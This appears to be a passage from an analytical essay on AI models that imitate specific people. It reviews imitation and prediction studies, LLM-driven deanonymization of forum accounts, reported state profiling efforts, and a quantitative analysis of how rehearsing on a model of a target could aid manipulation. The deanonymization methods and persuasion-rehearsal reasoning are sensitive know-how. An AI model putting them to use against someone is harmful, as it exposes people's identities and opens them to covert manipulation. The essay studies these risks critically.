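*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models built from the message histories of 12 people could pass as them. In three-minute chats, 114 people who knew them talked with either a model or the real person, then said which they thought it was. The best model passed as the person in 44.44% of conversations. It was a small model fine-tuned on the person's messages and connected to a store of their memories. The best model that used only prompting passed in 25%.

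The real people passed only 70.53% of their tests, because their own friends and relatives took them for machines in the rest. A perfect imitation would therefore also score about 70%, and the best model scored a little under two-thirds of that. The prompted models tended to be too polished and enthusiastic. The fine-tuned ones sounded better but sometimes changed the subject for no reason, perhaps because real message histories are full of reactions to events outside the chat.

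The *Individual Turing Test*, whose models convinced strangers but not acquaintances, used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning mainly helped the models match the volunteer's style in everyday chat, while retrieving old messages helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. Asked to choose between big cities and small ones, the volunteer picked big cities and gave a reason. The model with fine-tuning alone replied that both had their appeal and asked the question back, which sounded natural but didn't give the volunteer's preference. Models that combined fine-tuning and retrieval did best overall.

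A third design compares the machine's imitation of the target with imitations by the target's friends. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, the target and an imitator. The human participants all know each other. When both players were human, interrogators correctly identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing.

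The team then built an AI system to play as the lead author, using an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends preferred the system to another friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system played against the author, his friends correctly picked him in 13 of 20 rounds.

The samples are too small to show that the system imitates the author better than his friends do but worse than he does. Coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. The study also didn't show that the system was indistinguishable from him, because a result of 13 out of 20 is compatible with friends recognizing him anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time. The author was also answering two chats at once during those rounds, and the system ran on Gemini 1.5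 Pro, which was an old model by 2026.

The friends' comments are more useful than the scores. They thought the system overdid the author's emojis and catchphrases. One friend called the other player incompetent, got no reaction, and became suspicious because the real author "would've pushed back". Wellyanto and colleagues had instructed the system to stay on topic, which may explain why it didn't react. This would be a serious fault in rehearsal, because if the simulated Pruitt never pushes back, everything the lobbyist tries on her will seem to work.

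*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test that uses multiple choice instead of live conversation. Models were given samples of a person's past writing and had to pick which of four replies that person wrote. On a subset of questions that humans also answered, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 60% of the time and the humans' majority vote was right 66% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. In the social media part, the wrong options were real replies by other users to similar posts, so a model couldn't succeed just by choosing the most human-sounding reply.

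Du and colleagues kept only the 2,000 of 8,045 social media examples in which the real reply most clearly fitted the person's history, so the test is easier than real life. Recognizing a reply is also easier than writing one. When GPT-5 wrote its own reply, a judge, also GPT-5, matched it to the person's real one only 48.5% of the time.

### Decisions and expert writing

Chess has the best data on individual decisions. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) started with Maia, a set of models that predict the moves of typical players at each skill level, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 400 players. The individual models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best skill-level model. They could also identify almost perfectly which of the 400 had played a given set of games.

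An advantage of 4 or 5 percentage points in matching a player's moves can be enough to identify him almost perfectly. Suppose the model of the right player matches 55% of his moves and the model of somebody else matches 50%. A single move barely distinguishes them, but over a hundred games of forty moves each, the right model matches about 2,200 moves and the wrong one about 2,000, while chance typically shifts each total by only about 30. By adding up many such small advantages, *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) could pick players out of a pool of 47,864 with only 5.4% less accuracy than from a pool of 400.

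A manipulator usually needs to predict a single decision rather than an aggregate of thousands. Even general models of human chess play often mispredict individual moves. Maia-3, a recent version, matches 57.1% of moves, according to *Amadeus* (2026). This may be partly because people don't always play the same move in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) notes that this variation makes simple move matching a poor measure of a player's style.

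The individual models also needed a lot of data. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that they beat the general model only for players with at least about 5,000 recorded games. At forty moves a game, that is about 200,000 decisions by one person. Newer methods need far fewer games because they start from models of similar players, but Pruitt may have cast only a few hundred votes in her ten years on the council.

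The Dennett chatbot, which could pass for him among strangers, instead wrote short answers to ten philosophical questions. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), the 25 experts on Dennett's work picked the real answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. So the chatbot often fooled the experts too, but its answers were not interchangeable with his. The test didn't measure whether the chatbot's answers matched Dennett's views. An expert could reject an answer because of a clumsy phrase even if Dennett would have agreed with its conclusion, or accept one that he would have disputed.

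Helm and colleagues forecast roll-call votes in the US Congress with 87% accuracy, but that figure should be compared with the accuracy of forecasts based on party membership alone. Most members vote with their party most of the time, so a program given only party labels would already do well. To show that a model has captured an individual politician, a researcher would have to look at votes where members broke with their party or the party had no position. Pruitt's undecided vote on the mill is one example.

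Good survey predictions don't carry over to decisions, and the clearest evidence is the five economic games in the study by Park and colleagues. With only demographic facts, the model's predictions were off by 0.27 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the interview and survey answers they were off by 0.29, no better than assuming that everybody makes the average choice (0.28). When the same people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so there were individual patterns that the model failed to predict.

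Park and colleagues also repeated five published experiments that measure how a change in the situation alters people's responses. One tested whether people blame someone more for harm that seems intentional. Even when given the interview and survey answers, the models exaggerated these effects by a median factor of 4.9. The models got the relative sizes of the effects roughly right, but five experiments are too few to prove much.

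Anyone who rehearses on a model could therefore overestimate how well an argument will work. If the simulated Pruitt softens a great deal when the lobbyist mentions closed shops, the real one might hardly soften. The experiments measured average effects across groups, so they don't show how much a model would exaggerate one person's response.

### Do better models and more data help?

Newer models are much better than older ones at recognizing a person's writing. In Du and colleagues' multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 47.5% of the time, GPT-5 71.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 76.2%. Familiarity with the material may explain some of this, since models did best on the part with characters from old novels, which were probably in their training text.

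Survey prediction has improved much less. Park and colleagues' interview-based models matched about 69% of answers both with GPT-4o in the original study and with Opus 5.5 in the rerun. The rerun used a stricter set of questions, so the comparison may understate progress. Peng and colleagues got no better results when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Their highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

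Training a model to predict people has helped more than switching to a newer general one. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers to the same survey questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above the 72.8% that Opus 5.5 reached without such training. Fine-tuned with demographic facts alone, it reached only 62.2%, so it still needed detailed information about each person. An operator could train a model this way only if many other people had already answered the question he wanted to ask the target. None of these studies varied only the model's size, so they don't isolate its effect.

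The first part of a person's data usually improves a model's accuracy the most. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth, about 24 minutes of talk, kept roughly three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic facts. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary reduced accuracy even less, which suggests that what people said mattered more than how they said it.

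Imitating someone's conversation benefits more from having a large amount of their writing. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, a model with the memory system passed as the target in about 25% of conversations after fine-tuning on 500 examples, 35% after 4,000, and 44% with the full message history. In the *Individual Turing Test*, imitations of the volunteer's messages became more like the real ones, measured mostly by overlapping words, with up to about eight years of history, and then levelled off. Older messages can make a model worse if the person has changed.

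Another thousand posts about potholes would thus probably make the property company's model sound a little more like Pruitt but barely improve its forecast about the mill. One candid conversation with her about what the town should do with empty buildings might improve the forecast more than all of those posts.

### Sounding like Pruitt and predicting her

With the best current methods, the company could probably build a model that fools residents who have never met Pruitt, and fools her friends some of the time in short chats. On survey questions close to subjects she has written about, the model would also have a decent chance of predicting her answers better than a model given only her age, party and income. On questions far from those subjects, it might do little better. There is no good evidence that it could predict how she will vote when her party, or its local equivalent, doesn't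 determine her vote.

People are likely to judge such a model by talking to it, which tests whether it sounds like Pruitt but not whether it reproduces her opinions. She might plausibly say that the mill scheme is a disgrace or that it's the best offer the town will get. Either reply would convince a stranger if it were in her style, but only one can match what she actually thinks.

The company also has much more data on Pruitt's style than on what persuades her. Each of her roughly four thousand posts shows her vocabulary, punctuation and way of starting an argument, but the company may have only two or three examples of her changing her mind in public. Those posts show at most which argument came before the change. They can't show whether a different argument would have worked as well, or whether she had already made up her mind after a conversation at home that she never posted about.

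## How can someone be modelled who never agreed to it?

An operator can often improve a model of Pruitt without asking her, because other people already hold much of the information that would help. Pruitt never posted about the conversation at home, for example, but she may have texted her sister about it afterwards. If she did, her sister can show those texts to anybody.

Bonagiri and colleagues defined the shadow twin in June 2026. Their definition depends on the target's knowledge and consent, not on the quality of the model. A shadow twin of Pruitt could therefore be a poor likeness, and she couldn't tell whether it works just from learning that it exists.

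### Where the data comes from

A model can more easily imitate people who appear often in its pretraining data, such as senators. But Bukingolts (2025) points out in *Mimetic AI Systems* that it can also imitate a private person who is absent from that data, because it has learned general patterns of human expression and can apply them to a sample of her writing.

For most people, the operator has to find that sample, and public posts are the obvious place to look. In 2025, OpenAI reported that China-linked users had asked its tools for code to extract profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) suggests that they may have wanted the data for targeted influence. The requests show an interest in collecting data about individuals, but they do not show that anyone modelled those people.

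Private messages are harder to get but more revealing, and each one leaves a copy with the person who received it. In spring 2026, Chinese programmers released ex-skill, a tool that uses someone's WeChat history with a former partner to imitate the partner, including the cold one-word replies. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) quotes a user who claimed to have uploaded 20 gigabytes of screenshots, only to get the reply "she never loved me". The claim was probably a joke, and there is no published test of how well ex-skill works. But the best imitations of conversation in the experiments described earlier also used private messages, which the targets had handed over themselves. A former partner can hand over the same kind of data without asking the target. Those messages show only one side of her life, though, and how she argued with a partner may be a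 poor guide to how she would respond to a lobbyist.

Ex-skill was a spinoff of colleague.skill, which does something similar with workplace records. Zhou Tianyi, the 24-year-old researcher who developed colleague.skill, wanted to preserve his team's institutional memory, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). The program imports data from workplace apps such as Feishu and DingTalk, and can write weekly reports and review code. It was also advertised as replicating a departing colleague's personality and strategies for avoiding blame.

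Nearly 15,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub bookmarked colleague.skill within days, which shows interest but not whether it works. In *Colleague Skill*, a South China Morning Post article, Jiang treats it largely as a meme among anxious young workers and calls its abilities "supposed". The only workplace replica with a published review barely counts as an emulation. A gaming company in Shandong province used a former HR specialist's chat logs and documents to make an AI system that answers routine questions. A colleague called it "a bit dumb" and said it could follow only simple instructions. The specialist had agreed to the replica and found it "kind of fun", so it isn't a shadow twin either.

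Employers can also record more than messages. *When workers become 'skills'*, citing Reuters, reports that Meta has introduced systems that capture its employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Meta's stated purpose is to train AI systems to do work, not to imitate particular employees. Someone could still use these records to learn how an employee works, but they contain less than her messages do about what she believes or what would change her mind.

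Purchased data can cover people who write nothing. Bonagiri and colleagues list it among the possible ingredients of a shadow twin, along with medical and educational records. Governments may also obtain such information without buying it. Leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing data company, describe a database with about 23 million household registration records from Taiwan, roughly one for every resident. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the records came from closed databases but doesn't explain how GoLaxy got them. Records like these can supply facts about someone's life, but no examples of how she reasons or talks.

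A chat assistant's memory could supply those examples. Suppose Pruitt asks an assistant to help her think through the mill vote. She lists her doubts, rejects two arguments, and comes back the next evening to admit that the traffic study has changed her mind. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that a chatbot with memory becomes more like a cognitive digital twin as it builds a long-term picture of a user's beliefs, emotional patterns and vulnerabilities. They present this as a risk, and don't claim that any provider has used its records for manipulation. The property company would have to get the record from Pruitt or the provider, so the provider is the operator with the easiest access.

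### Inferring what the target never said

A model can fill some gaps in its data by inferring unstated facts from stated ones. Suppose an anonymous forum user in a city of 100,000 people mentions, in different posts, that she works nights at the hospital, that the ferry made her late and that her daughter starts school this year. If one resident in 50 works nights at the hospital, 2,000 people fit the first clue. If one in ten of those takes the ferry, 200 fit the first two, and if one in 25 of those has a child starting school, only eight fit all three. She has not given her name or age, but a reader can now guess her age to within a decade or two and may need only one more clue to identify her.

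Pretraining makes language models good at this kind of inference. In an early demonstration in 2023, Staab and colleagues used language models to infer personal attributes from forum posts. A skilled investigator might have noticed everything the models did, but the models made the work cheaper, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They go further and try to identify the people behind accounts.

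Researchers had known for decades that a few facts can single somebody out. An older study cited by Lermen and colleagues found that a zip code, birth date and gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans. But identifying the person behind an anonymous account this way took either structured data or hours of skilled work, and few people were worth the effort. Lermen and colleagues had language models do this work. In some experiments, an AI agent searched the web for the person. In others, models compared an account with a fixed pool of candidates and either picked a match or declined to answer.

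| Task | People correctly identified | Share of the system's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, by searching the web | 67% | 90% |
| Scientists in redacted interviews, by searching the web | 27% | 82% |
| Hacker News accounts, matched to LinkedIn profiles in a fixed pool | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reddit accounts, matched across film forums in a fixed pool | 2.8% | 99% |

The 338 users in the first row were on Hacker News, a technology forum, and had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. Lermen and colleagues removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tested whether the agent could still find each person. This cost between one and four dollars per profile. An older matching method, adapted to the task in the third row, identified only 0.1% of people at the same precision.

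The results for Hacker News probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide. People who link to their LinkedIn pages have little reason to keep their employer or home town out of their posts. The fixed-pool experiments also always included the right person among the candidates, which an operator can't count on. The models did much worse on the film forums, where they found fewer than one person in thirty.

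The interviews are a more realistic test because the participants' identities really had been concealed. Anthropic, an AI company, had released partly redacted transcripts of conversations between its AI interviewer and 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the transcripts of the 33 who had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the team judged nine of the names correct but couldn't fully verify them. Removing names from a conversation with an AI system may therefore not stop others from identifying the speaker.

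Identifying the author of pseudonymous writing makes a model of her more dangerous, because the operator can combine that writing with what she says under her own name. Suppose Pruitt also writes under a pseudonym on a forum for people whose family businesses have closed. There she describes the last day of her father's shop and thanks a stranger for persuading her not to keep the building. If the company links the posts to her, it gains a frank description of a painful subject and a rare example of her changing her mind.

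A wrong link would make the model worse. In the first experiment, the agent named the wrong person 25 times. An operator who trusted such a result would mix a stranger's posts with the target's, and might not notice that they were rehearsing on a blend of two people.

Inferring facts is also easier than inferring character. An employer or a home town can be checked against other records, and several clues may point to the same answer. No such record shows which argument Pruitt would find moving, and the models built to predict people's personality scores from their writing succeeded only on certain traits. A shadow twin may contain many accurate facts about her while its predictions of how she would react are still mostly guesswork.

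### A senator, a forum user and a retired bus driver

How much a model draws on the target herself, rather than on people like her, depends on what she has left behind. A senator leaves the most material. Her speeches, votes and interviews are probably in the pretraining data already, and an operator can retrieve more. But Helm and colleagues found that a name alone did little to improve imitations of members of Congress, so an operator still needs other material even when the target is famous. Most of a senator's public record is also about politics and meant for an audience. If an operator asks the model how she would respond to an old friend in financial trouble, it may have to rely on what a typical politician of her age and party would say.

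Someone who has argued on a forum for ten years under a pseudonym may be easier to model in conversation than the senator. He writes his own posts, often carelessly, and answers people who disagree with him. His posts may show which objections he ignores and which ones make him give way. His main protection is that an operator who knows only his real name has to find the account first. The model would also be less reliable on subjects he hasn't written about. If he has written two thousand posts about cycling and none about money, it could predict his response to a proposed bike lane fairly well, but its prediction for a pension scheme would mostly reflect how similar men who cycle would respond.

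The bus driver has retired and has never posted anything. An operator could perhaps buy her age, address and a few facts about her household, and the model would fill in the rest from data on similar women. Bonagiri and colleagues call this a proxy model. It would go wrong where she differs from the group, as would a model of Diego built from other patients' data. For instance, unlike most retired drivers, she might support the mill scheme because it would give her grandson a job.

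Having no online record therefore makes the bus driver hard to emulate, but it doesn't stop anyone from treating a model of her as accurate. It also protects her only while the people she writes to keep her messages private. If her daughter uploads eight years of family messages, the operator could end up with a better model of how the bus driver talks in private than of how the senator does.

### Profiles of politicians

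The best-documented effort to compile profiles of politicians for influence campaigns is by GoLaxy, a company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state institution. GoLaxy denies any government affiliation. In 2025, two Vanderbilt University researchers obtained 399 pages of its internal documents, apparently from a disgruntled employee. The documents are now public as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

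In these documents, GoLaxy claims to have virtual profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 American political and public figures. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) adds that every member named in the documents was a Republican. The Online Citizen instead reports data on all members of the 117th Congress, apparently mistaking 117 members for the 117th Congress.

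The documents don't show how detailed the American profiles are or what GoLaxy does with them. The company denied building psychological profiles and said it relied mainly on open sources. Former American officials told The New York Times they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

The research group Doublethink Lab analysed the 170 files on Taiwanese politicians, and The Online Citizen reports that they list details such as party, past jobs, birthplace, education and religion, with a short biography. A file like that could go into a language model's prompt, but it can't respond to anything on its own. GoLaxy also planned to label people in Taiwanese news articles as hardliner, friendly, swing or objective. An operator might be able to use such a label to decide whom to approach, but not what to say.

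Some accounts of GoLaxy describe "personas" that adapt to a single target. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* quotes Goldstein, one of the two researchers, as saying that these are "in theory, tailored to the individual". The personas are fake people who talk to the target, not models of the target, although adapting to one person makes them sound much more like shadow twins. For instance, a persona might pose as a fellow hardware shop owner to befriend Pruitt without anyone having a model that predicts what Pruitt will say back. This is personalization, though a person-specific model could help someone design the persona.

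One plan in the documents comes closer to modelling, since it involves simulating the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences. But it concerns audiences rather than named individuals, and it is only a plan. Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (April 2026) reported that the fake accounts researchers had traced to the company were at an early stage, and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be largely in testing. The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy collects profiles and wants to use them for manipulation, but not that it has an emulation of anyone, so they don't support Kat Cammack's allegation about digital twins of Congress.

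Geedge Networks, a second Chinese company, sells internet censorship and monitoring systems. Documents from the company describe how its researchers explored whether language models could predict what people it considered "harmful" would do next. The models would build behavioural profiles from data on people's locations, social ties and browsing, which those people never chose to publish. Benson and Goldstein (2026) write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that a shortage of advanced chips seems to have slowed the work. They say the system's abilities are unclear and its predictions may be weaker than its designers hope, but that a state can also do harm by acting on a wrong prediction about a harmless person.

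### Products that use real people's names

Companies can sell imitations of people based on little more than their names and published work. In August 2025, the writing service Grammarly began offering paying users an "expert review" of their work, with suggestions presented under the names of writers such as Stephen King and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had been dead for nearly thirty years. AI systems generated the suggestions from the experts' published works, as Hiltzik (2026) explains in *Why an AI firm known for fighting plagiarism has real authors*, and many if not all of the experts had never given permission. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* found that the experts also included fairly obscure academics.

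One of the experts was the journalist Julia Angwin, who learned about her imitation from her colleague Casey Newton's newsletter. She told Wired that it suggested unwieldy sentences and that she "was surprised at how bad it was", according to Futurism's *Grammarly Forgot to Mention Something in Its Giant Apology*. Newton, who was also on the list, found the advice so generic that he wondered why Grammarly had bothered to use real names, according to Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature*.

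Angwin sued Grammarly's parent company in March 2026, and the company withdrew the feature and apologized the same week. She and Newton had reason to be angry, so they weren't neutral judges, and nobody published a test of whether replacing one expert's data with another's changed the advice. But if the advice was as generic as Newton thought, the replacement would have changed little. The feature misused people's identities but gave little insight into how to influence them.

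A startup called Artificial Societies offers to simulate how investors, buyers and "policy influencers" will react to a client's message before the client sends it. The simulated people are based on public data about "actual individuals", according to p-sharpe's *Launch HN*, a post by the founders. The founders advertise this as a way to test messages on whole audiences, and their claims are marketing. A client who wants to know how a thousand investors will react on average can tolerate large errors about each one, as long as the errors roughly cancel out. The property company wants to persuade only Pruitt, so it would need the simulation to be right about her.

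## Why would a model of a person help someone manipulate them?

Even an accurate simulation of Pruitt helps the lobbyist only if practising on it leads him to say something more persuasive than what he would have said anyway.

### Practice that leaves no trace

In 2022, McIlroy-Young and colleagues argued that a model of a person would help someone manipulate them, giving the example of a job applicant who has a model of her interviewer. She could rehearse the interview dozens of times, describing her career boastfully in one run and modestly in the next, to learn which manner he prefers and which facts to leave out. She might also discover that he follows baseball, owns two dogs and went through a difficult divorce, and bring up these subjects to build rapport. A journalist could spend days practising on a model of the person he is about to question. A chess player could try a move against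 a model of her next opponent and, if it failed, take it back and try another.

Rehearsal has four advantages over trying things on the real person. Each attempt costs almost nothing, there is no limit on the number, the lobbyist can undo any of them, and Pruitt never sees them. If he tries a clumsy argument on the real Pruitt, she will remember it the next time he calls, and she may warn her colleagues. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that people usually have to reveal something about themselves to learn about someone else, and that a model removes this mutual risk. They compare it to *Groundhog Day*, the film in which a man relives the same day over and over and uses what he learns to court a colleague. (In the film this mostly gets him slapped. Unlimited practice doesn't help if nothing he could say would work.)

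In his article for general readers, McIlroy-Young warns that someone who practiced enough on an accurate model of a person might control a conversation with her, keep it away from certain topics without her noticing, or convince her of things she wouldn't normally believe.

People already prepare for important conversations. A suitor can ask his date's friend for advice, much as a chess player can study her opponent's old games. But the chess player has to work out for herself how her opponent would play in a position that never came up in those games, whereas a model of the opponent gives her an answer immediately. McIlroy-Young and colleagues expect models to be better than people at making such predictions, but they call it an open question whether playing against a model is better preparation than ordinary study.

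### Exact copies

Rehearsal would work best on an exact copy of the target. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) considers a future with digital minds, which run as software that anyone with access could duplicate. An attacker could experiment on one copy to find its psychological vulnerabilities, perfect an attack, and then use it on all the other copies of the same mind (its "copy clan").

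If a copy starts in the same state as the original, receives the same words and involves no randomness, it must respond in the same way. The attacker can therefore test an attack on the copy and know whether it will work before using it on the person. He can also use the results of one long search against a million victims.

Neither advantage fully applies to Pruitt. There is only one of her, so the company can use what it learns only once. Even a perfect copy made on Monday would be slightly out of date by Thursday, after she had argued with her brother and read the traffic study. The company can still practice for free and without being seen, but only on an imperfect likeness.

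### How much a search can gain

A little mathematics shows how much the imperfection matters. Suppose the lobbyist drafts *n* messages. Each would have some true effect on Pruitt's view of the mill scheme, which we can call T and measure relative to the average draft. T has two parts:

T = G + P

G is the part of the effect that the message would have on anyone, and P is the part specific to Pruitt. A draft that includes a clear traffic study might have a high G, while one that mentions closed hardware shops might have a high P. We can choose the units so that T has a variance of 1 across the drafts. If P accounts for a share *s* of that variance and is unrelated to G, then G accounts for the remaining 1 − *s*.

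The lobbyist can't see T, so he gives each draft a score, for instance from the reactions of the simulated Pruitt, and sends the draft with the highest one. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores and the true effects. If both follow a bell curve, a draft that scores *x* standard deviations above average has an expected true effect of ρ*x*. The gain from the search is therefore

expected gain = ρ × (expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution)

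The expected maximum is about 1.54 for 10 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A lobbyist with perfect scores and 100 drafts gains, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations over sending one at random. For large *n* the maximum is roughly √(2 ln *n*), which grows very slowly, so going from 100 drafts to 1,000 adds only 29% to the gain.

A perfect person-specific model captures both parts of T, so its ρ is 1. A perfect general model captures G but nothing about Pruitt, so its ρ is √(1 − *s*). The table compares them with a poor person-specific model whose ρ is 0.2.

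| Gain from the best of 100 drafts | Specific part is 10% of the variance | Specific part is 50% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect person-specific model | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Perfect general model | 2.38 | 1.77 |
| Poor person-specific model | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The perfect model of Pruitt beats the perfect general model by about 5% if the specific part is small, and by about 41% if it is half of the total. So the value of modelling her depends heavily on how much people differ in what persuades them, rather than in how persuadable they are overall.

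The poor model of Pruitt does much worse than the good general one in both cases, and more drafts won't make up the difference. Even with a million drafts, its gain would be only about 0.97. If the specific part is half of the variance, the perfect general model does better than that with eight drafts. The company might therefore do better to hire someone who knows what persuades people in general, even if that person knows nothing about Pruitt.

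A sensible operator would combine the two kinds of information, but weak personal information adds little. In the right-hand column, if the lobbyist has the perfect general model and adds a personal score that correlates 0.2 with P, his gain rises from 1.77 to 1.81.

General scores of this kind already exist. For one experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicts how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This made the open models in the experiment more persuasive to real people, while personalization added little. The part specific to each person may be small, or the personal information, mostly a starting opinion with a short explanation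 and some demographic facts, may have revealed little about it.

The gains in the table also depend on how much the drafts differ. If all hundred have nearly the same effect on Pruitt, the best one is hardly better than the rest, however good the model is. Selection helped the leading commercial chatbots less, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because the chatbots' replies varied less.

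### The wrong correlation

The published tests of digital twins don't give us ρ. Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.197, for example, is close to the poor model's value in the table, but it compares different people's answers to one question, whereas ρ compares the effects of different messages on one person. A model could rank all seven council members correctly by how easily they give way, yet be useless for choosing a message for Pruitt because it assigns every message the same score for her. Another model might rank messages well for Pruitt without distinguishing her from her colleagues, if most of what makes a message work on her also works on them.

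A study of messages about quitting smoking comes closer to what the lobbyist needs. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 young smokers, who each judged ten messages on five-point scales. Language models received a smoker's profile and ratings of seven messages, then predicted that smoker's ratings of the other three. The best models predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question. Language models that didn't receive the person's past ratings did so at most 39% of the time.

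Past reactions clearly helped. But some people rate almost everything highly, and a model can learn that from seven ratings without learning which message suits them best. When the twins were used to pick out highly rated messages, their selections beat a random choice, but they chose up to 25 from the whole study, not the best message for each smoker. A smoker may also rate a message very helpful and still smoke, so Han and colleagues want tests of actual behaviour. Their accuracy figures also can't substitute for ρ.

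### When the search finds the model's mistakes

Anyone who picks the message with the highest score tends to pick one that the model overrates. This is Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The formula already allows for ordinary random errors. With a ρ of 0.2, the winning draft scores 2.51 standard deviations above average in rehearsal but only 0.50 above average with the real Pruitt.

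A search can also make things worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how, with a large AI model standing in for human judges. They trained smaller models to predict its preferences, then had these choose the best of more and more answers. The true quality of the chosen answer rose at first and later fell, following the formula

R = d(α − βd)

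R is the improvement in true quality, and d measures how hard the search was. For the best of *n* answers, d² is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so d is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 3.2 for 60,000, the largest number tested. The constant α reflects how much of the early improvement is real, and β reflects the damage from searching too hard. Quality peaks when d equals α/(2β). Larger scoring models had a smaller β, so they allowed more searching before quality fell.

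Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any that the scoring model had learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, a long search for high-scoring answers will turn up absurdly long ones. Similarly, the company's model may have learned that Pruitt likes local history, and after five hundred drafts the lobbyist could end up with a message that mentions the town's Victorian mayors nine times, which the real Pruitt would find strange.

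A search can also find messages that work on the model only because it treats a coincidence as a cause. If Pruitt writes about closed shops mainly at Christmas, when she is in a generous mood, the simulated Pruitt might soften whenever closed shops come up, but mentioning them to the real Pruitt in March would have no effect.

A few very large errors can spoil a search that would otherwise work well. In an invented example, the model of Pruitt has a fairly high ρ of 0.7, but one draft in 200 makes it stop imitating Pruitt and agree enthusiastically, as a helpful assistant would. These drafts always get the top score, but they work no better on the real Pruitt than a random draft.

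| Number of drafts | Chance that at least one triggers the fault | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1.02 |
| 50 | 22% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 39% | 1.06 |
| 500 | 92% | 0.17 |

The lobbyist would do best to stop at around fifty drafts. He could also read the winning draft before using it, which would catch nonsense but not a plausible argument that works only on the model.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version of this. Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme ones are much more common than a bell curve allows. If errors are heavy-tailed and extreme true effects are rarer than extreme errors, the true quality of what is selected falls back to that of a random choice as the required score rises. If errors are light-tailed, as on a bell curve, and independent of true quality, selecting for higher scores keeps improving true quality. The scoring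 models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed, but they doubted that real errors are independent of true quality. Nobody has established which case applies to language models playing particular people.

More data about what the target finds persuasive makes it worthwhile to search through more drafts. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained scoring models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers. The maximum gain from search grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. According to their theory, the number of drafts worth trying should increase roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

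This favours general models over models of individuals. A company can collect tens of thousands of conversations that show what persuades people, but it may have only two or three examples of Pruitt changing her mind. Gao and colleagues' scoring models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Those models were small by current standards. A newer one starts out with much more knowledge of people and should need fewer examples, although most of that knowledge isn't about Pruitt.

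### Over coffee

The formula describes sending one message, but the lobbyist is planning a conversation. Every reply the model gets wrong takes the rehearsal further from what will happen. If each simulated reply has an 80% chance of being close enough to Pruitt's real one, and the errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that the first five replies are all close enough and an 11% chance that the first ten are. By the same calculation, a chess model that predicts 57% of an opponent's moves has about a 6% chance of predicting all of the next five correctly.

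This probably overstates the problem, because small deviations matter less in conversation than in chess. Pruitt can phrase an objection in many ways that all call for the same answer, and the lobbyist can return to his plan after a digression. Still, he will probably benefit more from rehearsing his opening than from rehearsing his response to her seventh objection.

He can also adjust as they talk. If the real Pruitt frowns at the traffic study, he can drop it or have the model suggest a new argument based on what she has just said. The chatbots in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues worked this way, with a new choice at each turn based on the conversation so far.

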